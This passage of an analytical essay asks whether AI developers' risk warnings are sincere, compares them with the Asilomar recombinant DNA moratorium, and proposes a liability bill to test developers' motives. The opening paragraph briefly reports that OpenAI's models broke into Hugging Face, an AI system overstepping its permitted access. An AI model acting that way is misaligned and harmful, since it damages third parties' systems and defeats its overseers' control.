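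Branch is right about the omission. The letter came five weeks after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, but the signers attributed the danger to "models around the world" becoming more capable. This makes the risk sound like something that happens to developers, a complaint The Independent's writer had made about the 2023 statement. The advice is mostly good, since hospitals need to patch their software whoever is to blame. A sincere developer who accepted Pachocki's argument about defence would sign the letter, but so would a seller of defensive AI, so it is poor evidence of anyone's motives.

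### The Asilomar meeting

Some scientists have warned about their own work and stopped it. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked researchers around the world to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Berg had already shelved an experiment of his own. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made similar precautions compulsory for the researchers it funded.

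The biologists gave up little by stopping. They lost some months and perhaps the credit for a discovery, and almost nobody was yet selling products made this way. Their field was small enough for colleagues to notice anyone who cheated, and a few public funders could punish them. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing, and must pay some of that even if customers don't want the computing. Asilomar therefore shows that people can sincerely warn about their own work and stop, but it doesn't show that AI developers who continue are insincere.

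Many of the biologists also lobbied against bills that Congress considered in 1977 to regulate their experiments, and none of the bills passed. By then new evidence had made the danger look smaller, so their opposition may well have been honest, and their earlier warnings did not commit them to supporting every rule that followed.

### What the evidence cannot separate

The record is evidence against advertising or distraction being the main reason for the warnings, though companies may benefit from both. It does not show whether developers warn because they sincerely believe they are in a race, or to protect themselves from blame or burden their rivals. A frightened developer and a cautious lawyer would both publish the risks, and a company could support rules for the whole industry out of either sincere belief or a wish to burden rivals. One person can have all of these motives, and executives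 at the same company can have different ones.

A bill could help distinguish these motives if it required audits of every large developer and left them fully liable for disasters. A company that sincerely wanted to slow the race should support it, while one that mainly wanted protection from blame should oppose the liability clause. To expose a wish to burden rivals, the bill would also have to put the company that supports it at a disadvantage to its competitors, for example by limiting the most capable models when that company has the lead.
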